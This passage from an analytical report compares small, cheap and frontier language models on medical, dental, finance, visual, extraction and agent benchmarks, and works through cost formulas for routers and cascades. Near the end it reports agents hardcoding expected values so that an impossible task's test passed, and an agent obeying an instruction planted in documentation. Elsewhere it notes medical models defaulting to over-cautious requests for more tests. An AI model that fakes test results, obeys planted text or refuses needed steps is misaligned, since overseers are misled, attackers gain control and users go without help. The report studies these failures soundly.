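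Scores differed greatly between types of decision, which the average doesn't show. When a guideline permitted several treatments and the model had to choose the one that suited the patient, the cheap model, GLM-5, scored 45.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 49.7%. Even the expensive models did poorly when they first had to work out which part of the guidelines applied. GPT-5.5 did best, with 21 of 110 decisions right, while Claude got 19 and GLM-5 got 2.

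Zhang and colleagues also counted serious failures, in which a model recommended action when the guideline called for more information, or chose a treatment before confirming the patient was eligible. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did this on about 21% of guideline decisions. The other seven models, including all five open-weight ones, did it on 4.2% to 7.7%. The cheaper models have a real advantage here, but largely because they are cautious. The seven models committed to a course of action on at most 9% of decisions, and a model that always asked for more tests would never fail in this way. Excessive caution can also lead a model to pass over the right next step, which Qwen 3.6-Plus mentioned in its reasoning but did not choose on 9% of decisions.

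All the models failed on the same 36% of the guideline decisions and the same 66% of the case decisions. The 66% is less alarming than it sounds, because the study counted whatever the treating doctor did as the right answer, and journals prefer to publish unusual cases. The study also provides little evidence about models small enough to run on a laptop. It gives no model sizes, but one of its open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. GPT-5.5 was a month old when the researchers ran the test in May 2026, and OpenAI has since released several stronger models.

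In dentistry, models also scored lower on cases than on exams. *GlobalDentBench* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 8,978 questions covering 88 countries and regions. Average accuracy was 81.3% on multiple-choice exam questions, 64.5% on short-answer questions from textbooks and 22.3% on questions from published cases. By type of reasoning, accuracy was 74.0% for recall, 55.6% for routine reasoning and 35.7% for decisions that depend on the individual patient. Unlike the medical study, this one did not ask the same questions in each format, so the cases may simply be harder, but high exam scores were still a poor guide to how the models handled cases.

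The table gives the average score across the three formats for the six models whose costs the researchers discuss.

| Model | Average score | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 63.3% | $18.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 61.6% | $3.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.7% | $19.59 |
| Grok-4 | 57.8% | $38.14 |
| GLM-5 | 56.4% | $5.48 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.5% | $1.37 |

Gemini 3 Flash Preview nearly matches the leading model at a fifth of the price. But it also graded the short-answer and case questions, including its own answers, and models can give higher grades to answers written in their own style. Its grades agreed with those of human experts more than 98% of the time, so any such bias is probably small, but even a small bias could affect the comparison because the gap between the two models is under two points.

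Across all twelve models, 31% of answers to the case questions were unsafe, and 4.5% risked permanent or life-threatening harm. The rate of unsafe answers ranged from 16% to 46% between models. The three worst models included Qwen3.5-Flash, which is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, and Grok-4, the most expensive model in the table. Qwen3.5-Flash also had the second-highest rate of severe errors. All twelve models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

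### Financial analysis

Finance has some of the most recent comparisons. *FrontierFinance* (August 2026) tested AI agents against a marking scheme. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 46.4% at $0.90 per query, compared with 49.2% at $4.06 for Claude Fable 5, then a frontier model, and 46.8% at $3.03 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer could get within three points of the best model for less than a quarter of the price. Kimi K3 is far too big to run on a laptop, so this is again evidence for cheap models rather than small ones. The software around the model affected both score and cost more than the choice of model did.

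*DeepFinance* (2026) tested 22 model configurations on due diligence, the checks an investor makes before a large deal. The cheaper models did far worse than the frontier models, which were still current in early December.

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.6% | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.3% | $1.17 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 47.2% | $0.69 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 29.8% | $0.50 |
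| Inkling-Small | 10.9% | $0.15 |

Choosing Inkling 2 Small over GPT-6.1 Terra saves 19 cents but lowers the score by 17 points, which is a poor bargain for anyone about to invest millions. GPT-6.1 Sol is a better bargain because its score is statistically tied with GPT-6 Astra's. The two finance tests differ in tasks, models and date, so they don't show that the gap grew between August and November. But they suggest that a cheap model that does well on financial queries may not do well on a whole deal. Inkling 2 Small used 6.4 million tokens per task, so errors had many chances to accumulate.

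These scores depend heavily on tools. In *When Hallucination Costs Millions* (2025), every model scored between 12% and 28% on questions about financial markets without tools. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, was competitive with Claude Opus 4 at less than a hundredth of the cost, but both are now well behind the frontier.

### Images and diagrams

Small models did worst on pictures. *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (Huti, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) contains 701 puzzles from primary-school exams in Zambia and India. A typical task is to choose the shape that completes a pattern, or to work out what a folded and punched sheet of paper looks like when unfolded. Each puzzle has four options, so guessing gives 25%.

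Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google, and a 3-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral both scored in the mid-20s, about as well as guessing. The best open-weight model, Kimi-K2.5, reached 60%, but it has a trillion parameters, and few schools could host it. Google's inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash came first of 45 models with 78%. It cost $0.50 per million input tokens and beat rivals that cost ten times as much.

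Multiple choice inflates these scores. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 60% means it knows about 47% of the answers, and 78% means about 71%. Huti and colleagues set the bar for classroom use at 94%, the share of questions on which three adults all agreed. Average accuracy also fell from 38% on clean images to about 30% on those with obvious visual noise, such as photocopying marks, which are common in schools with little money.

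These results are from January 2026 and are likely to be out of date. The best score at about $0.10 per million tokens had risen from 30% to almost 40% over the previous year, and the study predates newer small models such as Qwen3.8 27B. A later test of chart reading, *Do you "see" what I "see"?* (2026), found large differences in cost even among cheap models. The smallest GPT model answered all the questions for less than $1 but was the least accurate. The most accurate model, a somewhat larger GPT model at high reasoning effort, cost about $55.

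### Extracting facts and sorting texts

Small models do best when the answer is in the text or belongs to a fixed list. For these tasks, developers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on thousands of examples of a single task.

Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Good Clauses*, describe such a model for law. Olava Extract reads a contract and fills in 26 fields, such as the parties, the governing law and the notice period. A frontier model wrote the 89,517 training labels, so this is a form of distillation. The researchers compared it with five large models on 24 contracts in which lawyers had labelled 508 items. They measured precision, the share of a model's extractions that are right, and recall, the share of the labelled items it finds. F1 combines the two:

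F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Olava Extract had an F1 of 0.842, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.820 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.817. The lead is narrow, the sample was small, and the researchers did no significance tests. They also work for Onit, which makes the model. The large models were given no worked examples, and the scoring penalised answers in an unexpected format, which favours a model trained on that format. GPT-5.4 had the highest recall, finding about 14 more labelled items than Olava Extract, and a lawyer who fears missing a clause might prefer it despite its additional false positives. Olava Extract was weakest on a contract's annual value, where its F1 was 0.33 and Claude Opus 4.6's was 0.48. That field may require adding up or converting sums, not just copying them.

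The cost advantage is real but smaller than the researchers report. They put the model's cost at $0.018 per contract, compared with $0.149 to $0.456 for the large models. However, the 24 contracts took 6 minutes 27 seconds on two Nvidia H200 data-centre cards, which comes to $0.036 per contract at the stated $4.01 per card-hour. The published figure seems to count only one card. Processing contracts one at a time would cost about $0.29 each, which is more than four of the five large models cost. The model saves money only for firms with many contracts to process at once. Onit doesn't disclose the model's total size, and two H200s are far more powerful than a laptop. The large models were recent in May 2026, but their makers have since replaced them.

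Stronger evidence for fine-tuning comes from political science. Researchers who compare parties across countries label each statement in an election manifesto with one of 56 codes. Li and Fang (2026), in *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, tested whether general models could do this from instructions. Trained people had already coded the 150,000 test statements, which were in 32 languages. Four cheap models chose the right code for 21% to 34% of statements. On a shared sample of 30,000, stronger models from the same four companies scored 10 to 16 percentage points higher. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 48.4%, both at low reasoning effort.

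ManifestoBERTa, a much smaller and older type of model fine-tuned on coded manifestos, got 51.9% right on 51,716 statements from outside its training data. The best cheap model got 33.7% of them right. Li and Fang did not run the stronger models on these statements, but ManifestoBERTa would probably beat them too, because the cheap models scored almost the same on both samples. Human coders in an earlier study did about as well as ManifestoBERTa, matching the official coding 47% of the time on a British text and 60% on one from New Zealand.

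General models fail here partly because the codes don't follow ordinary usage. The scheme has separate codes for opposing economic growth and for protecting the environment. In three of the four model families, the cheap model labelled 38% to 51% of anti-growth statements as environmental, and the stronger model mislabelled 60% to 64% of them this way. Training on a large collection of coded statements can teach a model a codebook's conventions, but greater general ability doesn't.

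El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026), in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, found the same division over a wider range of tasks. They compared ten language models with 26 embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. An embedding model with only 212 million parameters scored 89.6 on classification, compared with 85.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best language model in the study. Part of this lead comes from labelled examples, which only the embedding models were given. A full run of the benchmark cost $0.01 with the small model and $154 with Gemini. But Gemini scored higher at finding relevant documents, with 64.5 compared with 56.0 for the best embedding model, and its lead was widest where the search required reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro is no longer Google's best model, though a stronger one would hardly close so large a cost gap on classification.

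A researcher labelling thousands of texts also needs to know which labels to distrust. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) examined small models that score a fixed list of labels instead of writing an answer. Their confidence was a better guide to their accuracy than that of 16 of the 19 language models tested. Three frontier Claude models did better than the small models, and the best had a typical gap between confidence and accuracy of about 7 points, compared with 16 for the small models. A researcher who checks only low-confidence labels could therefore miss more errors with a small model than with the best Claude model.

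## Tests of multi-step tasks and of small and large models combined

A model can label a statement or fill in a contract field in one step, but much professional analysis takes many steps that depend on each other. An analyst looks something up, uses the result to decide what to check next, and ends with a recommendation. Agents work the same way, reading each tool's result before choosing the next step. A small model can manage most of these steps individually but may still fail to complete the whole sequence, and developers then have to decide which parts of the job to give to a larger model.

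### AgentFloor

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, May 2026) tested 16 open-weight models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters against OpenAI's GPT-5. Its 30 tasks form six tiers of five, and each tier adds one new demand.

All models used the same eight tools, which search an invented database, compare records, check constraints and submit a decision. Because the data is invented, the models are very unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The database also never changes and needs no internet connection, so a run can't fail because a website is down. A run scores zero unless the final answer is exactly right, the model made the required tool calls, and it did nothing forbidden, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist.

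The main comparison is between GPT-5 and the open-weight model with the highest overall score, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. Each pair of runs had the same task, wording and run number. Three wordings, three runs and five tasks gave 45 pairs per tier, or 270 in total.

An ordinary significance test can't show that two models are equally good, because a small sample often misses a real difference. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore fixed a margin of 10 percentage points in advance and counted two models as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lay within that margin in either direction. Both models passed about 60% of runs. Gemma 4 was ahead by 0.4 points, with an interval from −4.0 to +5.1, so the two were equivalent overall.

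| Tier | New demand | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | follow instructions without tools | 100% | 80% | +20.0 (+8.9 to +33.3) |
| A | make one tool call | 100% | 98% | +2.2 (0.0 to +6.7) |
| B | use one tool's output in the next call | 73% | 82% | −8.9 (−24.4 to +6.7) |
| C | choose the next step from a result | 53% | 51% | +2.2 (−13.3 to +17.8) |
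| D | combine several sources and resolve conflicts | 40% | 42% | −2.2 (−20.0 to +15.6) |
| E | carry out a long plan under lasting constraints | 0% | 10% | −10.2 (−18.4 to −2.0) |

Gemma 4 is 9 runs ahead on tier A0, 1 ahead on A, 4 behind on B, 1 ahead on C, 1 behind on D and 5 behind on E, for an overall lead of one run. The totals are nearly equal because its lead on the easiest tasks offsets its deficit on the hardest, so a company whose agents mostly draw up long plans would not see this parity.

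The win on the easiest tier is also doubtful. All nine of GPT-5's failures there came from one task, summarising an incident, because GPT-5 used technical words that the scoring program's keyword search didn't recognise. Karmakar and Chatterjee count this as a real failure, since smaller models pass the same task, but a human reader might well have accepted the summaries. Without that task, GPT-5 would be about three points ahead overall, though the two models would probably still be equivalent at the 10-point margin.

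On tiers B, C and D, 45 pairs are too few to tell whether the models differ. The interval for tier B ranges from Gemma 4 being 24 points worse than GPT-5 to 7 points better. The firm results are that Gemma 4 scored higher on A0, the models are equivalent on A, and GPT-5 is better on E.

Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend small models for routine steps and frontier models for long planning. Their results support the first recommendation well, since models with 3 or 4 billion parameters were reliably above 80% on the two easiest tiers. The evidence for the second is weaker. Neither GPT-5 nor any open-weight model was reliably above 60% on tiers C, D and E, and GPT-5 completed only one in ten tier E tasks.

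GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so a small model in May 2026 roughly matched the frontier of nine months earlier. That is close to the ten-month lag that Epoch AI's scores imply for models that fit on one consumer graphics card. Current frontier models are much better at long tasks than GPT-5 was, and most open-weight models trail far behind them on Terminal-Bench-Science. A rerun of AgentFloor with a current frontier model would probably show a wide gap on the upper tiers, where GPT-5 had a lot of room to improve.

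Gemma 4 cost less per passed task than GPT-5, but the size of the saving is uncertain. GPT-5 cost $0.033 per passed task, and Gemma 4 cost $0.0022 on a Mac, a fifteenth as much. On a rented data-centre card, the figure for Gemma 4 is $0.011, a third as much as GPT-5. The Mac figure assumes a flat $0.50 an hour and excludes idle time. The data-centre figure seems to multiply the Mac's running time of 9.6 seconds per run by the card's price of $2.50 an hour. A data-centre card should run the model faster than a Mac, so the saving there is probably more than threefold.

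### How agents fail on long tasks

Tasks on tier E take 8 to 12 tool calls, so small errors can compound, but that is only part of the reason for the low scores. In 39% of its runs on this tier, GPT-5 made at least two successful tool calls and then stopped before finishing the task. In another 24%, it wrote a plan and made at most one call. It never called a nonexistent tool. Gemma 4 ran out of steps in 41% of its runs, called nonexistent tools in 36%, and stopped early in 23%.

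The two models fail differently, so a fix for one may not help the other. Doubling the number of steps allowed raised GPT-5's score on one purchasing task from 1 in 9 to 4 in 9 but hardly changed its other scores, since it seldom ran out of steps. On the same purchasing task, Mistral's Ministral 3 8B had been doing the analysis correctly but writing its answer as ordinary text. An added instruction to submit the decision with the proper tool raised its score from 0 in 5 to 5 in 5. The same instruction made no difference for four other models, including GPT-5 and Gemma 4.

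Karmakar and Chatterjee tested the most natural remedy, telling four models to plan first, then act, then submit. All four did worse overall, by 5 to 33 points. Ministral 3 8B followed the instruction not to call tools while planning, wrote a careful plan, and stopped there. Reasoning had mixed effects. On tier B, turning it off raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score by 12 points but lowered the 14-billion-parameter version's score by the same amount.

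Size predicted the results poorly. Ministral 3 14B scored lower than Ministral 3 8B on every tier, with 24% against 84% on single tool calls. The 8B model also had the highest score on tier E, 16%, beating GPT-5. That may be luck, because the tier has only five tasks and this was the best of 16 open-weight models. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model passed 93% of single tool calls but only 16% of two-call chains. Karmakar and Chatterjee think an incompatible tool format may explain the drop. A buyer who tested only one small model could easily draw the wrong conclusion about small models in general.

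Another possible remedy is to divide the work among several small models. *Rethinking Scale* (Wang, 2026) compared three arrangements of open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters: the model alone, one agent with tools, and a group of agents with a router that passes work between them. Tools and step-by-step reasoning improved results substantially. The single agent had the best balance of performance and cost, while the group added coordination overhead for little gain. This fits the results on AgentFloor's harder tiers, because handing work over is itself a multi-step task, and a small coordinator is likely to lose track of it in the same way.

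### The argument for small models inside agents

Researchers at Nvidia make the best-known case for using small models in agents. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) define a small model as one that runs on a common consumer device fast enough to serve one user's agent. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They argue that such models are capable enough for most agent tasks, suit the work better than large models, and cost less.

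They argue that developers buy a general-purpose model for an agent and then use long instructions to restrict it to a few narrow jobs, such as reading a command or filling in a form for a tool. A small model fine-tuned for those jobs doesn't need the other abilities. It can also learn a single output format, which matters because a tool call in the wrong format fails. An agent can use a different model for every call, and its logs provide training data. Belcak and colleagues consider 10,000 to 100,000 logged examples enough to fine-tune a small model for a specific job. They estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion parameters.

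Peter Belcak and his colleagues estimate that small specialist models could take over 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT (an open-source agent that imitates a software company), 40% in Open Operator (an open-source agent that automates office workflows) and 70% in Cradle (an open-source agent that operates other programs from screenshots). They based these estimates on reading how the agents work, and did not swap the models and measure the results. In a talk recorded in Arize's *NVIDIA’s Peter Belcak Distills Why Small Language Models are the Future*, Belcak calls the work a position piece and advises keeping a strong general model for planning and decisions.

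Giving some calls to a small model can also reduce the share of tasks finished correctly, because errors accumulate across calls. Suppose a task takes 20 calls of equal size, and a small model handles 12 of them at a tenth to a thirtieth of the price. The total cost falls by 54% to 58%. But if the large model gets each call right 99.5% of the time and the small one 99%, the chance of finishing without an error falls from 90% to 85%. The savings may justify the extra errors when sorting emails but not when preparing a loan decision.

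Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument. It makes graphics cards that run small models at home, and its post *How Small Language Models Are Key to Scalable Agentic AI* presents the paper alongside Nvidia's own Nemotron models and NeMo software. Nvidia also sells the data-centre chips that run the largest models, but it still has a reason to favour any plan in which thousands of businesses train their own models. Even according to this post, large models remain unmatched at complex problems that can't easily be split into parts.

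#### Objections

Belcak and colleagues discuss several objections, including that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, however narrow the task. They answer that fine-tuning can close the gap and that agents split problems into parts so simple that broad understanding hardly helps. The manifesto-coding and contract results show that they are right about fine-tuning. Their second answer is weaker, because some model has to split the problem, and small models fail at that kind of planning.

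Fine-tuned agents also improve mainly on tasks like those they were trained on. *Teaching a 4B agent enterprise tool use*, by Toloka, a company that sells training data, describes a 4-billion-parameter agent trained on ten simulated business systems. Reinforcement learning raised the share of tasks it solved in a similar eleventh system, also made by Toloka but not used in training, from 11.2% to 43.5%. The whole training programme raised its score on another organisation's public customer-service benchmark only from 56.6 to 59.4.

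Another objection concerns economies of scale. A company that rents out a popular general model can keep its machines busy all day, while a firm's own specialist model may sit idle most of the time and needs staff to maintain it. Belcak and colleagues accept this view as valid and call the matter unsettled. Prices since then mostly support the objection, at least for rented models. On Artificial Analysis' tests, Qwen3.8 27B costs far more per task than GPT-6 Luna, which scores higher. The claim that small models are "necessarily" cheaper to use is therefore wrong, though they may be cheaper for a firm with a steady load on its own hardware.

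The researchers also invited criticism by email. In the one letter that NVIDIA has published, from July 2025, Alexei Novikov raises the possibility that reasoning models will replace carefully arranged agent workflows. Belcak replied that small models can reason too. That is true, but it doesn't answer Novikov's point that a strong enough model might do the whole job without anyone dividing it into small, repetitive parts. Novikov also gives a better argument for small models, which is that many financial firms can't legally send customer data to an outside provider.

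Despite these objections, the central proposal has held up because it never required small models to do everything. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) takes the same position, with small models as the default and large ones for the hardest cases. The difficulty is identifying those cases.

### Routing and cascades

Developers combine models to save money. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tests them on building a working agent within a budget. The easy budgets cover a frontier model such as Claude Opus 5 in every conversation, so the developer mostly needs to write good instructions. The hard budgets cover only cheaper models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 or Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the developer has to divide the work between models and cut every unnecessary token.

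A system can divide work between small and large models in two basic ways. A router chooses a model based on the task, before any model answers. In a cascade, the small model answers first, the system checks the answer, and doubtful cases go to the large model.

A router pays for only one model per task, but it has to guess from the question alone whether the small model will cope. A cascade can look at an actual answer, but it pays twice for every task it sends up. Its expected cost per task is:

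expected cost = small-model cost + checking cost + (escalated share × large-model cost)

Karmakar and Chatterjee's figures can serve as an example. One run costs $0.0067 with Gemma 4 on a rented card and $0.020 with GPT-5. If a check costs $0.001 and a quarter of the tasks go up, the cascade costs

$0.0067 + $0.0010 + 0.25 × $0.020 = $0.0127

per task, or 36% less than using GPT-5 for everything. With Gemma 4 on the Mac, at $0.0013 per run, the total is $0.0073, which saves nearly two-thirds. By then more than two-thirds of the money goes on the quarter of tasks that GPT-5 handles, so a still cheaper small model would save little more. Even a free small model with a free check would leave a bill of $0.005. A router that sent up the same share would cost $0.010 plus whatever the router itself costs.

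The accuracy of a cascade is:

accuracy = (kept share × accuracy on kept answers) + (escalated share × large model's accuracy on escalated tasks)

Both accuracies depend on which tasks the check sends up. Suppose the small model gets 75 of 100 tasks right. The large model gets 85 right, made up of 70 of those 75 and 15 of the 25 that the small model gets wrong. If the check sends up exactly the 25 wrong answers, all the kept answers are right, and the large model solves 60% of the rest:

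0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 60% = 90%

| The 25 tasks that the check sends up | Cascade's accuracy |
|---|---|
| all 25 that the small model got wrong | 90.0% |
| 15 that it got wrong and 10 that it got right | 83.3% |
| 25 picked at random | 77.5% |

The cost is the same in every row. A perfect check makes the cascade more accurate than the large model alone, because it keeps the small model's answers on the five tasks that only the small model gets right. A mediocre check makes the cascade slightly less accurate than the large model, at two-thirds of the price or less. With a useless check, most of the money spent on the large model is wasted.

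Karmakar and Chatterjee name FrugalGPT (2023) and RouteLLM (2024) among the early systems that chose between models by predicted difficulty. Reasoning models have since complicated the choice, because a developer can pay for a bigger model or for longer reasoning. *RADAR* (Fernandez, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats model size and reasoning budget as a single choice.

*How to test agent cost-efficiency with Braintrust* (Hurley, 2026) compares measured results from several policies for handling customer-support tickets. It comes from Braintrust, a company that sells software for testing agents. The cheapest model alone resolved 68% to 70% of tickets. The frontier model alone resolved about 85%, at $0.019 per resolved ticket. Trying the cheap model first and escalating failures resolved about 93%, at $0.0125 to $0.0146 per resolved ticket.

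The cascade's lead over the frontier model comes partly from extra attempts. A frontier model that got a second try at its failures would also resolve more than 85%. Success means passing automatic quality gates, so the 93% may include wrong answers. The result is believable for routine tickets, but it is weak evidence of how the cascade would do on work where a good-looking answer can be badly wrong.

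#### Which model should be in charge

Most designs give planning to the large model and execution to the small one. Mane (2026), a software engineer, describes such a system in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, and has run it since August on a desktop machine and rented models. A local model with 27 billion parameters came close to a frontier model at making code changes that someone had already specified. Mane calls such work "labour" and gives it to the cheapest model that passes a check written in advance. Steps for which nobody can write a check in advance, such as deciding what is correct, count as "judgement" and go to the frontier model.

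This rule is more useful than one based on difficulty, because a long, tedious change can be hard for a person to make but easy to check. People can still misapply the rule by accident. An instruction to update a settings file "to match" seems to require only routine work, but if two files disagree, the model has to decide which value was intended. A cheap model tends to pick one confidently, and every later step relies on that choice.

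In December 2025 Nvidia presented the reverse arrangement, with a small model, Orchestrator-8B, directing larger models and tools. According to Nvidia's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems*, it outperformed GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, at lower cost. The scores measure the whole system, so they don't show that an 8-billion-parameter model has the knowledge needed for that exam. They do suggest that a small model can learn to choose which model or tool to use, even though small models without such training plan badly.

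In a report on its conference, AI Engineer (2026) says that routing tools are new and that developers haven't agreed on a standard design for them.

### A banking agent at 7% of the cost

*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 4 December 2026) reports an experiment on a banking benchmark. Because one prompt can lead different models to make different mistakes, Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. The experiment measured success on tasks not used in tuning, at three budget levels, and counted the cost of running the models from start to finish.

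Under the cost formula, a cascade that escalates tasks to the same frontier model it is competing with can get down to 7% of that model's cost only if it escalates at most 7% of tasks, even with everything else free. A saving this large must therefore come mainly from the cheap model doing nearly all the work itself, or from escalating to a larger model that is still much cheaper than the frontier one. Better instructions are a plausible way to achieve this. AgentFloor gives a small example, in which one added sentence took Ministral 3 8B from failing a task every time to passing it every time.

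The 7% leaves out developer time, which could easily be the larger expense. Suppose a frontier model costs $0.10 per conversation and a developer spends $10,000 worth of time adapting the cheap system. Each conversation then saves 9.3 cents, so the work pays for itself after about 108,000 conversations. A large bank would reach that number quickly, but a small credit union might not reach it before the next model came out and the instructions needed adapting again.

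A cheap agent could also match a frontier model and still fail most customers, because frontier models themselves score poorly on some banking tests. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes one such test, τ-Banking, in which the agent has to find the bank's rules for itself. Published results for frontier models are around 25% on a single try, and the best models reach only about 40% even when given the relevant documents.

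The method also requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. On τ-Banking, a program does this by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. A real bank has no correct state to compare against for new customer calls.

### Recognising wrong answers

A cascade saves money safely only if it can detect the small model's wrong answers. The model's own confidence is the cheapest signal of an error, but it can be a weak one. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, a page on a public leaderboard for agents, reports that GPT-5.2 completed 51.6% of tasks on an airline customer-service test. Its confidence separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.623, which means that if one success and one failure are drawn at random, its confidence was higher for the success 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

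By a rough calculation, that helps only a little. If the confidence scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, escalating the least confident quarter of the runs would catch about 32% of the failures, compared with 25% for a quarter chosen at random. GPT-5.2 is no longer a frontier model, and the best Claude models were much better at judging their own text labels. But small models also did worse than those Claude models at judging their own labels.

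When a model's results vary between runs of the same task, a router that looks only at the task also can't tell which run will fail, even if it estimates difficulty perfectly. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports 50 runs per model on each of 200 customer-service tasks, picked in a screening round. GPT-5-mini succeeded on some runs and failed on others in 123 tasks. DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model, had mixed results in 94.

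*Inference-Time Distillation* uses another signal, agreement between attempts, together with examples from a stronger model. The stronger model solves a small part of the job, and a cheaper model then does the rest, with relevant examples retrieved at every step. The cheaper model handles the steps on which its attempts agree. The method needs no training or answer key but, like majority voting, fails when the model keeps making the same mistake.

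A small model's check of its own work may be worse than no check. Mane built an impossible task, for which the honest result was a failing test. In 10 of 13 configurations, all using models from one family, the agent wrote the expected value into the code so that the test passed. A cascade that relied on that test would have kept all the faked results and counted them as savings. In a separate trial, an agent obeyed an instruction planted in a project's documentation in 16 of 20 runs. These are one engineer's tests of a few set-ups, so the exact rates matter less than the fact that these failures occurred.

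Mane's solution is to never have a model review its own work. A frontier model writes the specification and later checks the small model's finished change by reading only the change and the specification. If it had to read everything the small model had read, checking would cost nearly as much as doing the work. In the earlier example, raising the cost of a check from $0.001 to $0.010 increases the cascade's cost from $0.0127 to $0.0217 per task, which is more than GPT-5 costs alone.

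That remedy works well for programming, where a change is much shorter than the material it is based on. It works less well for diagnosis, because a reviewer can't tell from the conclusion alone whether the small model overlooked a line in the patient's history. The clinic can either have the large model reread the whole record or escalate more cases. With the original $0.001 check and the rented card, a cascade that escalates more than about 61% of its tasks costs more than sending everything to the large model.

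## Measurements of cost per task and per correct answer

A cascade saves money only if its small model costs less per task. This can't be determined from per-token prices alone, because models with nearly the same accuracy can differ more than twentyfold in how much text they generate.

### Token prices and token counts

*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 combinations of model and effort setting on 200 questions in mathematics, programming and science. It left out questions that nearly all or almost none of the models could solve and kept those on which token use varied most, so the gaps between models are wider than on ordinary questions.

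DeepSeek V4 Flash at maximum effort got 82.5% of the questions right and wrote 83,585 tokens per question on average. GPT-5.4 at medium effort got 82.0% right with 3,177 tokens. GPT-5.4 cost $15 per million output tokens at the time, according to *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing* (2026). Working back from Du and colleagues' totals, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about $0.28. For all 200 questions, that gives:

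GPT-5.4: 200 × 3,177 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $9.53

DeepSeek V4 Flash: 200 × 83,585 × $0.28 ÷ 1,000,000 = $4.68

DeepSeek's tokens cost about a fiftieth as much as OpenAI's, but its correct answers cost half as much, so it is still cheaper by a much smaller margin. For some other models the ranking reverses, and the model with cheaper tokens costs more per correct answer. The prices and costs per correct answer in this table are calculated from Du and colleagues' figures, which count only output tokens.

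| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Cost of 200 questions | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.40 | 3,776 | 41.5% | $0.30 | 0.4 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, max | $0.28 | 83,585 | 82.5% | $4.70 | 2.8 cents |
| GPT-5.4, medium | $15.00 | 3,177 | 82.0% | $9.50 | 5.8 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, max | $0.87 | 72,626 | 80.0% | $12.60 | 7.9 cents |
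| Qwen3.5-9B | $0.15 | 116,222 | 21.5% | $3.50 | 8.1 cents |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | $2.35 | 26,178 | 67.5% | $12.30 | 9.1 cents |
| GPT-5.5, medium | $30.00 | 4,692 | 86.0% | $28.20 | 16.4 cents |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $3.20 | 55,329 | 52.0% | $35.40 | 34.0 cents |

Qwen3.6-27B fits on one consumer graphics card and costs about a fifth as much as GPT-5.4 per token, but six times as much per correct answer. Gemma 4 31B is about the same size, and its output is almost as short as GPT-5.4's. It has by far the lowest cost per correct answer, but it gets fewer than half the questions right.

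Du and colleagues argue that small models often incur an "Overthinking Tax". Their main example is Qwen3.5-9B, which generated more than four times as much text as its 397-billion-parameter relative and solved a third as many questions. Its run was still much cheaper, but its long answers and lower accuracy left its cost per correct answer only slightly below the larger model's.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, measured how often a model with a lower token price costs more to run. They ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks and compared every pair of models on each set. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower token price cost more in total. The second version of the paper covers 12 sets, including agent tasks, and reports a share of 32%.

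In one example, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash both solved a contest problem about a lottery. GPT-5.2 wrote 1,023 tokens at $14 per million, which cost 1.4 cents. Gemini wrote 12,335 tokens at $3 per million, which cost 3.7 cents. Nearly all of the difference came from the reasoning before the answer. When Chen and colleagues left out the cost of reasoning tokens, the average number of reversals among the 28 pairs fell from 6.1 to 1.8 per set.

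By these figures, list prices correctly predict which of two models will cost less to run about seven or eight times out of ten, which is better than chance but not reliable enough for a large purchase. The study's most extreme reversal, 28-fold, is less informative because the paper's wording implies that the cheaper model in that pair, Claude Haiku 4.5, ran without extended reasoning. Chen and colleagues also didn't adjust for accuracy, so some of the models that cost more may have given more correct answers.

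A small trial can also mislead a buyer, because the cost per answer varies widely. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, gave Claude Fable 5 the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME contest. The median cost per problem was 10 cents, but one problem cost $1.99, nearly a third of the total. A buyer who had tried only five problems and missed that one would have budgeted too little.

### Cost per task among current models

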